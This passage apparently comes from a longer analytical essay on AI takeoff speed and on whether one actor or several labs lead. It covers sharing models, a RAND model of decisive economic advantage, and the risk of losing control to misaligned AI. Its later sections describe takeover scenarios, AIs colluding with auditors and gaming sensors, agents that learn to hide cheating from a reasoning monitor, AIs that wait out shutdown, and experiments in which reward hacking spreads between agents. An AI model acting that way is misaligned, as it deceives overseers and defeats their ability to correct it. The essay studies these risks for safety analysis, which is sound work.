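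| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| To B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| To C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The reproduction number for the whole group is the matrix's *spectral radius*, which for a matrix like this is the factor by which improvements eventually multiply in each round. If all three labs improve by one unit, each gets back 0.7 from its own work and 0.2 from each of the other two, for a total of 1.1. The spectral radius is therefore 1.1, so the three labs amplify progress together, though an improvement at any one of them would fade if that lab were alone.

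The same numbers show how labs could stay level. Suppose only lab A makes the first improvement:

| Round | Lab A | Labs B and C, each | Total | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.13 |

Sharing speeds up the labs as a group and narrows the gap between them. The total grows by 10 percent a round while A's lead halves. The lead halves because each round multiplies it by what a lab keeps for itself minus what it passes to each rival, or 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

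A spectral radius of 1.1 is still far too low for a fast takeoff. If each round takes six months, as Burtsev usually assumes, an improvement grows by only about 21 percent a year. In his runs with a single research system, going from human-level to superhuman AI takes almost 12 years when R peaks at about 1.06 and less than six months when it peaks at about 5.3.

Current feedback appears to be below 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a closely related condition. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in a general index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, three-fifths of what is needed, and they think it has been rising. Because they treat AI research as one system,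 their calculation doesn't distinguish between a lab's gains from its own AI and its gains from its rivals.

### Burtsev's three research environments

Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI research. In the first, closed labs share little, and the leading lab's own reproduction number starts at exactly 1. In the second, an open ecosystem, every lab starts below 1 but the labs share a lot. In the third, global competition, national blocs put in more effort but pass improvements on slowly and unevenly. Effort multiplies the basic speed of research, and the delay is how long an improvement takes to feed back into further research.

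| | Closed labs | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing between actors | Weak | Strong | Uneven |
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| First human-level AI | 10.40 years | 9.75 years | 8.97 years |
| First superhuman AI | 16.53 years | 12.58 years | 13.42 years |
| Time between the two | 6.13 years | 2.82 years | 4.45 years |

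Global competition reaches human-level AI first, but the open ecosystem gets from there to superhuman AI in less than half the time that closed labs need. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because sharing, effort, delay and the strength of each actor's own feedback all differ between the three environments. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate different mechanisms, and nobody has estimated them for real labs.

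The open ecosystem has lower effort and a longer delay than the closed labs. Both should slow it down, so its shorter transition must come from the two matrices, which Burtsev also chose. The simulation therefore shows only that strong sharing could outweigh less effort and slower development.

None of the three transitions is short enough to count as a fast takeoff. Each time also covers only the first actor to complete the transition, so it doesn't show how far behind the others are. Several labs could go through a fast takeoff side by side only if feedback were much stronger than in these examples and the labs shared enough to stay close together.

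### Would labs that share everything still race?

Burtsev sets each environment's research effort in advance. But if every discovery immediately reaches a lab's competitors, the lab may have less reason to hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) lets labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's business.

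When three identical labs keep their findings private, each uses half its computing power for capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. If every lab publishes all its findings immediately, the takeoff lasts 69 months. The labs stay exactly level, but they cut capability research to an average of 0.06 percent of their computing power.

The three labs slow down when findings are public, for two reasons. First, speeding up moves all three forward together, so no lab can gain a head start. Second, each lab's research contributes a third of the group's speed and a third of its danger, so a lab has no reason to accept more danger for a given gain in speed than the group as a whole would. When findings are private, a lab that speeds up gets a head start and counts only a third of the extra danger, because the other two labs bear the rest.

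This result depends on labs taking the danger seriously and on delay making AI safer. In Gan's model, if safety research taught the labs nothing, they wouldn't slow down even under a rule that bound them all. In practice, labs share discoveries more slowly and less completely than in the model. A lab still gets a head start if it publishes a few months late or keeps its best work private. Labs may therefore be most likely to race side by side when discoveries spread fast enough to prevent a large lead but slowly enough that each lab still hopes to gain one.

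### When small differences compound

The main objection to a level takeoff is that no two labs are identical. One will have slightly more chips or better AI researchers, and a process that amplifies improvements could amplify that difference too. Burtsev's matrix shows when this would happen. In these made-up examples, the reproduction numbers within labs B and C stay at 0.7, while the number within lab A and the amount passing between labs vary. The last column shows how much of the extra progress A gets compared with each rival once the pattern settles.

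| A's own number | Passing between each pair | Growth per round | A's extra progress compared with each rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.10 times | Equal |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.14 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.37 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 1.20 times | 24 times |

When a lot passes between labs, a small advantage in feedback gives A only about 20 percent more of the extra progress, and a larger advantage gives it more than twice as much. If A has the larger advantage and the labs share only a tenth as much, A gets nearly all of the extra progress. So the objection holds if one lab can sustain amplification by itself and little of what it learns reaches the others. It is much weaker if the labs need each other's discoveries to keep accelerating.

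Unequal computing power can have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that labs need a lot of it to test new ideas, and that some innovations help more at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one example. A lab with more chips may therefore find more improvements and gain more from each one. Labs with fewer chips have some advantage too, since they are under more pressure to be efficient and can take risks that would be too expensive in a larger training run.

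Even a growing gap in computing power may eventually stop mattering. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that each increase in computing power achieves less than the last, so developers with small budgets will end up close to the leaders. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on the measure. All developers whose effective computing power keeps growing exponentially eventually reach nearly the same level on a measure with a maximum, such as a test score, but the leader can stay ahead forever on a measure without one.

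Two models can score almost the same on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps and another on 0.1 percent. They score 99 and 99.9 percent on a test of single steps. But if any mistake makes a task fail, the first model has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has even odds of completing one of about 693. The objection is therefore stronger if a takeoff depends on AI carrying out long research projects alone, and weaker if it depends on abilities that are useful once they are good enough.

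Convergence also takes time, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that the leader can pull ahead at first even on measures where everyone later converges. In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends on whether discoveries spread before the takeoff ends. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A four-month delay would be a third of a one-year takeoff and two-thirds of a six-month one.

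## How could one actor gain a lasting lead without a sudden jump?

In a ten-year takeoff, a follower has time to copy almost anything, so a leader can stay ahead only if its advantage grows faster than rivals can copy it. The usual proposal is that better AI brings the leader more money, chips and research, which it uses to improve its AI again and extend its lead.

### The soft-takeoff scenario

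In the scenario that grew out of Kokotajlo's 2019 post, companies and governments deploy many capable AI systems across the economy. Progress is much faster than today but has no sudden jump, and each system has some incentive to cooperate and obey the rules. Then one system buys more computing hardware than its competitors and spends more time and money improving itself. This lets it do more research, which puts it further ahead, and eventually it can defeat all opposition.

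Kokotajlo's story is mainly about companies. At some point the leading ones "go quiet" and keep their discoveries secret. Some attract huge investments, while governments nationalise others and give them almost unlimited funds.

Christiano objected that a company that keeps its technology secret has less to spend on computing power than one that sells it. Rapid growth makes this worse, since the investors who could afford to support a secretive company one year may be relatively poor three years later. A company can reduce the cost of secrecy by selling what its AI does without revealing how it works, as search engines do, though customers may then try to train their own AI on its outputs. A government can fund secrecy more easily, because it can tax the companies that sell and spend the revenue on a secret project.

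Christiano accepted the scenario for states. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time as progress sped up, but he didn't think a company could plausibly do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take control of its government instead of outgrowing it.

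Reinvestment alone doesn't widen a lead, because rivals reinvest too. If one company has 100 chips, another has 50, and both expand by 50 percent a year, the first always has twice as many. If the first expands by 60 percent a year while the second stays at 50 percent, the first has almost four times as many after ten years. So the scenario requires the leader either to reinvest a larger share of its income or to get more out of each dollar because it is ahead.

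### How far ahead is far enough?

An actor that pulls ahead slowly may not need a very large lead. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) argued that the debate over how fast AI would improve had distracted people from the more useful question of which abilities an AI would need to take over, and how much better than humans it would have to be. This question hardly matters if AI becomes vastly superior at everything. Otherwise, an AI might need only one offensive ability that overwhelms humanity's defences, along with moderate skill at other things.

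Sotala's example is an AI that is better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, and reasonably good at logistics and production. It causes deadly plagues, then builds its own infrastructure with drone factories it bought legally. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that attackers usually benefit from new technology before defenders do. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, so a defender has to stop every attack. But Schneier added that society still mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it.

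Destroying society would also be self-defeating for an AI that relied on human-run power plants. Sotala's second requirement is therefore that the AI can rebuild afterwards, unless it expects humans to destroy it anyway and decides to take the risk. One of his readers pointed out that rebuilding gets easier as people automate more of their infrastructure. A slow takeoff allows years for that automation, but also for building better defences.

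A reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished between a "broad" advantage across many abilities and a "tall" one in a single important ability. Sotala describes a tall advantage, which could arise at any speed of takeoff and needs to last only long enough for one attack. It also requires a weakness that one ability can exploit, and whether such a weakness exists is hard to judge in advance. The economic arguments are about a broad advantage, which takes longer to build but doesn't require anyone to attack.

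### When bigger economies grow faster

Today a large economy doesn't necessarily grow faster than a small one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it got bigger.

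Forethought illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's initial output and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. If k is 0.05, a country with an output of 2 starts out growing 10 percent a year, and a country with an output of 1 starts out growing 5 percent:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 3 |
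| 8 | 10.0 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 1.82 | 11 |

Neither country makes a sudden leap, but the larger one keeps pulling further ahead. The formula eventually breaks down, since it gives the larger country infinite output in year 10.

It also assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output. If the two traded so freely that the growth of each depended on their combined output, both would grow at the same rate and the ratio would stay at 2. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of the world's output to pull away by limiting trade, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

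Forethought is less sure that a leader could prevent diffusion. Suppose American companies develop the best AI. Most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so the companies could earn a lot by having their AI direct workers in, for example, German factories. The first advanced robots might then be built in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there too. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

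A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that diffusion would stay at an ordinary human pace. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

### RAND's model of two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, models the contest between economic growth and diffusion. A *decisive economic advantage* is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't restore the balance. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

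- x, the technology gap: how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of work.
- z, the deployment gap: how much more work the leader gets done by putting AI to use.
- h, the hardware gap: how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.
- y, the income gap.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The leader begins with a head start in technology, deployment and hardware. After that fades, the gaps change as follows, with simpler letters in place of some of Sytsma's symbols:

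dx/dt = ax + β min(z, h)

dz/dt = bz + ρx − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ch + μy

The numbers a, b and c describe how each gap would change on its own. If a number is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower catches up, which in technology happens through copying. If a is positive, the technology gap widens on its own because better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

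The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds deployment back (τ). The leader then learns only from the AI it can run, so the first equation uses the smaller of z and h.

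| | Effect | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How quickly research becomes obsolete; estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research |
| b | Deployment gap on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| c | Hardware gap on itself | About −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
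| β | Deployment on technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ | Technology on deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ | Hardware shortage on deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| μ | Income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | Spending 0.3 to 10 percent of output a year on AI infrastructure |

Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If capital adjusts quickly and there is enough hardware, y is x + z, so a leader with a twofold advantage in both technology and deployment has four times the follower's income. If capital adjusts slowly, the leader has about 2.6 times the follower's income at first, and the ratio approaches four as investment catches up.

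### Why small changes in feedback matter so much

With plenty of hardware, only the first two equations matter. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps start out equal and each would close at a rate of 0.2 a year by itself, so a and b are both −0.2. Suppose also that β and ρ are equal. The two gaps then stay equal, and each changes at a rate of β − 0.2.

With cross-feedback of 0.15 each way, the gaps shrink by about 5% a year, halving about every 14 years. They grow by about 5% a year if cross-feedback is 0.25 each way, and so double about every 14 years. Because the gaps are logarithms, a twofold income advantage becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after the next.

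| Cross-feedback each way | Income ratio at the start | After 14 years | After 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

More generally, the gaps widen if a + b is above zero or if

βρ > ab.

In the example, ab is 0.04. Cross-feedback of 0.15 in each direction gives a product of 0.0225, which is too small, while 0.25 gives 0.0625, which is enough. The leader can therefore keep pulling away even while the follower copies its technology and catches up in deployment. This *development flywheel* requires no intelligence explosion. If a is positive, the gaps always widen, because b is negative in every simulation, which makes ab negative.

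A widening gap can still take a long time to become large. At 0.25, a twofold income advantage grows to about 6.6-fold in 20 years, while at 0.30 it grows to about 168-fold. Nobody knows β or ρ nearly well enough to predict which of these would happen.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can gain a *hardware moat*. It earns more, buys more chips, uses more AI, learns more from using it, and earns more again. If capital adjusts quickly, this loop widens the gap when

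βμ > a(c + μ).

If a and c are −0.2, learning is very strong and β is 0.9, the gap widens once μ exceeds about 0.036, which Sytsma converts to spending around 3.6 percent of output a year on AI infrastructure. If β is only 0.25, the threshold is about 8.9 percent. Sytsma equates the low end of the range, 0.3 percent, with global spending on cloud computing in 2025, and the high end with wartime mobilisation. A hardware moat would therefore take far more investment than in 2025, and how much more depends on β, for which there is no precedent.

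In a post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. The Chinese lab DeepSeek appeared to follow this pattern in January 2025, when it nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. But a follower that builds equally good models may still have fewer chips and use AI much less. In Sytsma's model, these differences can keep widening the income gap and eventually widen the technology gap too.

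### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations covering 20 years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and with capital that adjusted either quickly or slowly. About half (2,024) reached a 100-fold income gap. With a gap that large, a leader that spends 10 percent of its income on hardware spends ten times the follower's entire income.

About 21 percent of the runs moved back towards equality. In the remaining 28 percent, the gap was widening but stayed below 100-fold, and the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. These runs count as a decisive economic advantage in the model, but a leader that is 30 percent richer could hardly ignore everyone else.

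The length of the head start had little effect on whether gaps widened, but longer head starts led to larger gaps. When capital adjusted quickly, the gap reached 100-fold in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a 24-month head start. When capital adjusted slowly, the figures were 39 and 58 percent.

Technology was self-reinforcing in 1,942 (96 percent) of the runs that reached 100-fold. Of the other 82, 80 reached it through the hardware moat. Only two did so through the development flywheel alone, partly because a leader that deploys ever more AI tends to run short of hardware.

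The 96 percent figure partly reflects which values Sytsma sampled. Sytsma sampled a uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it would be positive in about five-eighths of the 4,000 runs, or about 2,500. By this calculation from Sytsma's numbers, about 78 percent of runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5.5 percent of the other 1,500 or so.

The overall share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap, about half, depends on the same choice. If a were positive in only a quarter of draws and the two rates stayed the same, the share would be about 24 percent. If a were never positive, it would be 5.5 percent. None of these figures is the probability that one bloc will come to dominate, because the draws give every value in a range equal odds for lack of evidence about which values are more likely.

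The upper end of the range for a is also weakly supported. Sytsma starts from estimates that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast, and picks four. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after diffusion. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. But this figure is how much the gap would grow in a year, while a is multiplied by the gap that already exists. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

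Self-reinforcing AI research doesn't guarantee that *a* is positive. If improvements passed quickly between the blocs, as they do between labs in Burtsev's open ecosystem, progress could accelerate in both blocs while the gap between them shrank.

Sytsma's "intelligence explosion" runs were also slower than the name suggests, taking about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold income gap, though a few took only three. Runs without self-reinforcing technology took a median of about 14.5 years. Most of the gaps in the model build up over a decade or more, as they would in a slow takeoff, although the model doesn't measure how long a takeoff lasts.

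### Could anything grow that unequal?

For a leader to go from the same income as a follower to 100 times as much in 20 years, it has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In another RAND growth model, embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points. If that were the annual difference between two blocs, the leader would be only about twice as rich as the follower after 20 years.

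The results are this extreme partly because the equations are linear and their coefficients never change. If a is 0.5 and nothing else affects technology, a 10 percent lead becomes more than a millionfold lead in ten years. Well before then, the leader would presumably hit physical limits or run out of easy discoveries. Sytsma acknowledges that if the follower caught up faster when it was further behind, fewer gaps would widen, and those that did would level off at some very large size. Such a gap might still be enough for dominance, but its size would depend on details the model leaves out.

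The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. If some tasks still need people, adding more AI achieves less. Sytsma finds that this weakens the feedback from deployment while AI does a modest share of the work, but that the weakening disappears as AI takes over. In the two-gap example, halving the product of β and ρ from 0.0625 to about 0.031 would bring it below the 0.04 threshold, so the gap would close. Human bottlenecks could therefore give a follower time to catch up early on, but they wouldn't protect it later if AI did nearly everything.

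### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. *Full-stack denial* means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. *Ecosystem containment* means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules about which vendors governments may buy from. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

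| Policy | Strength | Technology self-reinforcing | Technology not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When medium denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 4.9 years without self-reinforcing technology, but by only 0.9 years with it. Denial worked better when the follower started earlier. If the follower began well before the gap was fivefold, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps involving self-reinforcing technology.

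The percentages in the last column come from only about 80 runs, so the 67.5 percent could easily be ten points too high or too low even if the model is right. The success rate against self-reinforcing technology is low because denial lowers a too little to make most positive values negative. Weak, medium and strong denial lower a by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, which is enough for only 4, 8 and 12 percent of the positive values in the range. These figures are close to the success rates of 3.0, 6.2 and 11.5 percent. So the simulations show that small interventions fail against strong feedback, but they don't show that a larger one would fail.

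Denial may also be harder to carry out than to model. The follower has a fifth of the leader's income and must restrict the leader's chips. In practice, the United States, which leads in AI, has restricted sales of AI chips to China. A follower could restrict the leader's chips only if it, or a country willing to help it, controlled something the leader couldn't easily replace.

### From two blocs to allies and labs

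Sytsma's model has only two blocs, so the follower has no potential allies. Real followers could pool their markets and research, which is why Forethought considers half of world output so important. Kokotajlo doubted that such a coalition would work well for AI. He thought AI research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face than on millions of people trading, so a coalition would find it harder to share research than to organise an embargo. He also argued that a successful coalition would be just another project, which could gain a decisive advantage of its own. An alliance that keeps one country from dominating could therefore become dominant itself.

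The results apply even less directly to labs. In the model, a bloc has the income of a whole economy, which pays for factories, power stations and everything else that AI needs. A lab has to buy these things from other companies, and its government can tax it, regulate it or take it over.

Forethought considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more physical capital than everyone else, and the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought originally estimated that capital would double about once a year after AI reached human level, so the company would need almost nine years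 to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else's capital grew. Throughout that time it would have to keep its monopoly and prevent its government from intervening. Forethought later decided that the company could have much better AI by then and might double its capital faster, but still thought it unlikely that the company would outgrow the world.

A company therefore seems much more likely to dominate if progress is too fast for its competitors and government to keep up. A country or an alliance has more time, because it controls more of what growth requires. Its labs might remain close competitors throughout, all selling to the same growing economy, while that economy pulled ahead of other countries' economies.

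## Which case makes loss of control to misaligned AI more likely?

A lead in AI helps whoever holds it only while the AI does what they want. Loss of control to misaligned AI means AI systems with goals nobody intended end up making the most important decisions, and people can't take those decisions back. This could happen with one AI system or many, over months or decades.

Of the two unusual cases, a fast takeoff shared by several labs seems more likely to lead to loss of control. It leaves little time to find faults, and a lab that stops to look for them can quickly fall behind. A slow takeoff with one leader allows more time, but the outcome depends on one developer's AI and on whether its faults are visible.

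### Changing one thing at a time

The well-known takeover stories are useful here because some pairs differ mainly in speed and others mainly in the number of AI systems.

| Stories | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Economy and Production Web | Speed | Many AI systems that maximise production |
| Brain-in-a-box and soft takeoff with a decisive advantage | Speed | One AI system that defeats all opposition |
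| Brain-in-a-box and Flash Economy | Number of AI systems | A sudden jump to superintelligence |

In Production Web, companies deploy AI systems they have trained to maximise output or a similarly crude measure of success. These systems don't even try to win their overseers' approval. As in Flash Economy, people eventually die out, but it takes much longer.

The slower scenario leaves more time to improve alignment methods and pass laws, so it is harder to explain why nobody stops the disaster. The systems would probably cause visible accidents along the way, and companies would have to be under intense competitive pressure to keep deploying them. Comparing the two scenarios suggests that slower progress gives people more chances to respond but does not itself fix the misalignment.

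The speed of takeoff affects the conditions a single AI faces. After a slow takeoff, it has to overcome many other capable AI systems, which might help to stop it. But the world is also more automated by then, so the AI would need people less after taking control.

A sudden jump in intelligence might also lead to a slow takeover. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by choosing which hypotheses to test. A more intelligent agent chooses better, but each test takes just as long. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed about 9 units of time to make every discovery when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

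An AI that had to invent new physical technology before it could take over might give people months or years to react, though running many experiments at once would shorten that time. An AI that could take over by breaking into computers or seizing an existing weapon might face almost no delay.

Comparing Brain-in-a-box with Flash Economy shows that several superintelligences can be as deadly as one. In Brain-in-a-box a single AI overpowers everyone, whereas in Flash Economy a group of AIs takes over mainly through trade. But Critch gave all the systems in Flash Economy goals that ignore human survival, so the story doesn't show what would happen if some of them were aligned.

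These comparisons are also harder to interpret because the stories differ in the AIs' goals. Christiano's and Critch's slow stories all involve many systems, yet people lose control much sooner in some than in others. An AI can act earlier if its goals don't depend on keeping its overseers happy, because it only needs to stop people from taking control back. An AI that does have to keep them happy needs great skill to take control without their noticing.

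### What people can do with more time

A slow takeoff can reduce this risk because an early AI may fail in a way that alerts people, developers can repair the fault before they build a stronger system, and governments can pass and enforce rules. In a fast takeoff, the next system may arrive before anyone understands what went wrong with the last.

A slower takeoff could make researchers much more likely to find a dangerous fault in the leading AI. Suppose, for illustration, that they can study it thoroughly once every three months, and each study has a 20 percent chance of exposing the fault. They would miss it 64 percent of the time in a six-month takeoff, which allows two studies, but only about 1 percent of the time in a five-year takeoff, which allows 20.

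That calculation assumes the fault stays equally easy to find. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano imagines a factory AI that colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter without any real revenue. People respond by adding sensors and penalising collusion. Each repair fixes the problem they can see, so they become more confident. But they are still training AIs to make things look good, and the AIs eventually learn to control what the sensors report.

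There is some experimental evidence that penalties can have this effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes work by Baker and colleagues on AI agents that cheated at coding tasks. A monitor could detect the cheating by reading the agents' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

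If repairs like these cut the chance of finding the fault from 20 percent per study to 2 percent, 20 studies would miss it 67 percent of the time. Five years of testing would then be no more likely to find the fault than six months of testing would have been if the AI had not been taught to hide it.

The value of a slow takeoff therefore depends on whether a long series of small repairs can fix misalignment. If it can, delay makes the outcome much safer. If it can't, good engineers can make matters worse by preventing small disasters while the underlying fault passes into more powerful and more widely used systems. With less effective repairs, escalating accidents might persuade governments to halt development.

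Warning incidents may also be rare. An AI that plans far ahead could foresee that misbehaving would get it shut down, and wait until nobody could shut it down. The factory AI and the auditor AI would then never collude. An incident that does happen can weaken society, for example if AI advisers mislead politicians and people lose trust in the institutions that would have to respond.

Another drawback of a slow takeoff with one leader is that the leader has only its own accidents to learn from, and it may be able to keep them secret. When several labs have equally capable systems, an accident at one can warn the rest.

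### Do more labs add risk or protection?

Suppose four labs each have a 10 percent chance of building an AI that escapes control for good, and their failures are independent. If any one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If a catastrophe happens only when all four labs fail, the risk is

0.1⁴ = 0.01%.

The labs are equally careful in both calculations, but the risk is more than 3,000 times as high in one as in the other. A lab on its own would have a 10 percent risk.

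| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Risk with four labs |
|---|---|
| One | 34% |
| Two | 5.2% |
| Three | 0.37% |
| Four | 0.01% |

Having more labs increases the risk if a single escaped AI can take control, and reduces it if the other labs' AIs can contain one that escapes. One escaped AI would probably be enough if attacking were much easier than defending, as with an engineered plague. It might take several if an escaped AI needed money, chips and factories that other AIs could deny it.

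Small differences in timing can also cancel the effect of having more labs. If the leader's AI could disable the others before they were strong enough to resist, only the leader's failure would matter, and the risk would be 10 percent however many labs were close behind.

### How much would the failures have in common?

The risks in the table are calculated for labs that fail independently. If their failures were perfectly correlated, either all four would fail or none would, and the risk would be 10 percent whether a catastrophe required one failure or four.

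Real labs would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is some chance of a fault that affects all four labs, and the rest of each lab's 10 percent risk is independent:

| Chance of a fault that all four share | Risk if one failure is enough | Risk if all four must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 32% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 23% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A 1 percent chance of a shared fault barely changes the risk if one failure is enough, but multiplies it by about 100 if all four labs have to fail. Anyone who hopes that rival AIs will protect them should therefore worry a great deal about what those AIs have in common.

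Copies of the same model have almost everything in common. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, four-fifths of which used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

When the agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

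Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

Seeing accepted cheats also made other OpenAI models and two small open models cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A rival developer's AI might therefore resist when others cheat, but it's hard to know in advance which model will.

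The experiments suggest that failures are strongly correlated between copies of one model and more weakly correlated between models from different developers, so they are neither independent nor identical everywhere. But cheating on a programming test is very different from seizing power. The effect also didn't persist when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

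Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that real incidents support the same conclusion. When one copy of a model goes wrong in a situation, other copies in that situation are likely to go wrong too, because they influence each other or because something in their shared surroundings affects them all. Anderson concludes that a model should never monitor copies of itself, and that its monitor should ideally come from a different model family.

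A world with several leading labs makes independent monitoring easier, because it contains several families of strong models. If one lab is far ahead, any independent monitor will be much weaker than the AI it watches. A monitor from the same lab would be stronger, but it might have the same fault as that AI.

Whatever keeps labs close in capability during a fast takeoff would also make their AIs more alike. Labs that copy each other's successes can also copy each other's mistakes. If the labs shared so little that their failures were independent, one of them would be more likely to pull ahead.

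### Could some AIs protect people from the others?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

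They think people could survive with that much support. Small states influence world affairs by joining coalitions, and people might do the same even if most of the AIs didn't care about them. An earlier paper, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), also favors several competing AIs over one dominant AI, though it acknowledges that people could still be miserable.

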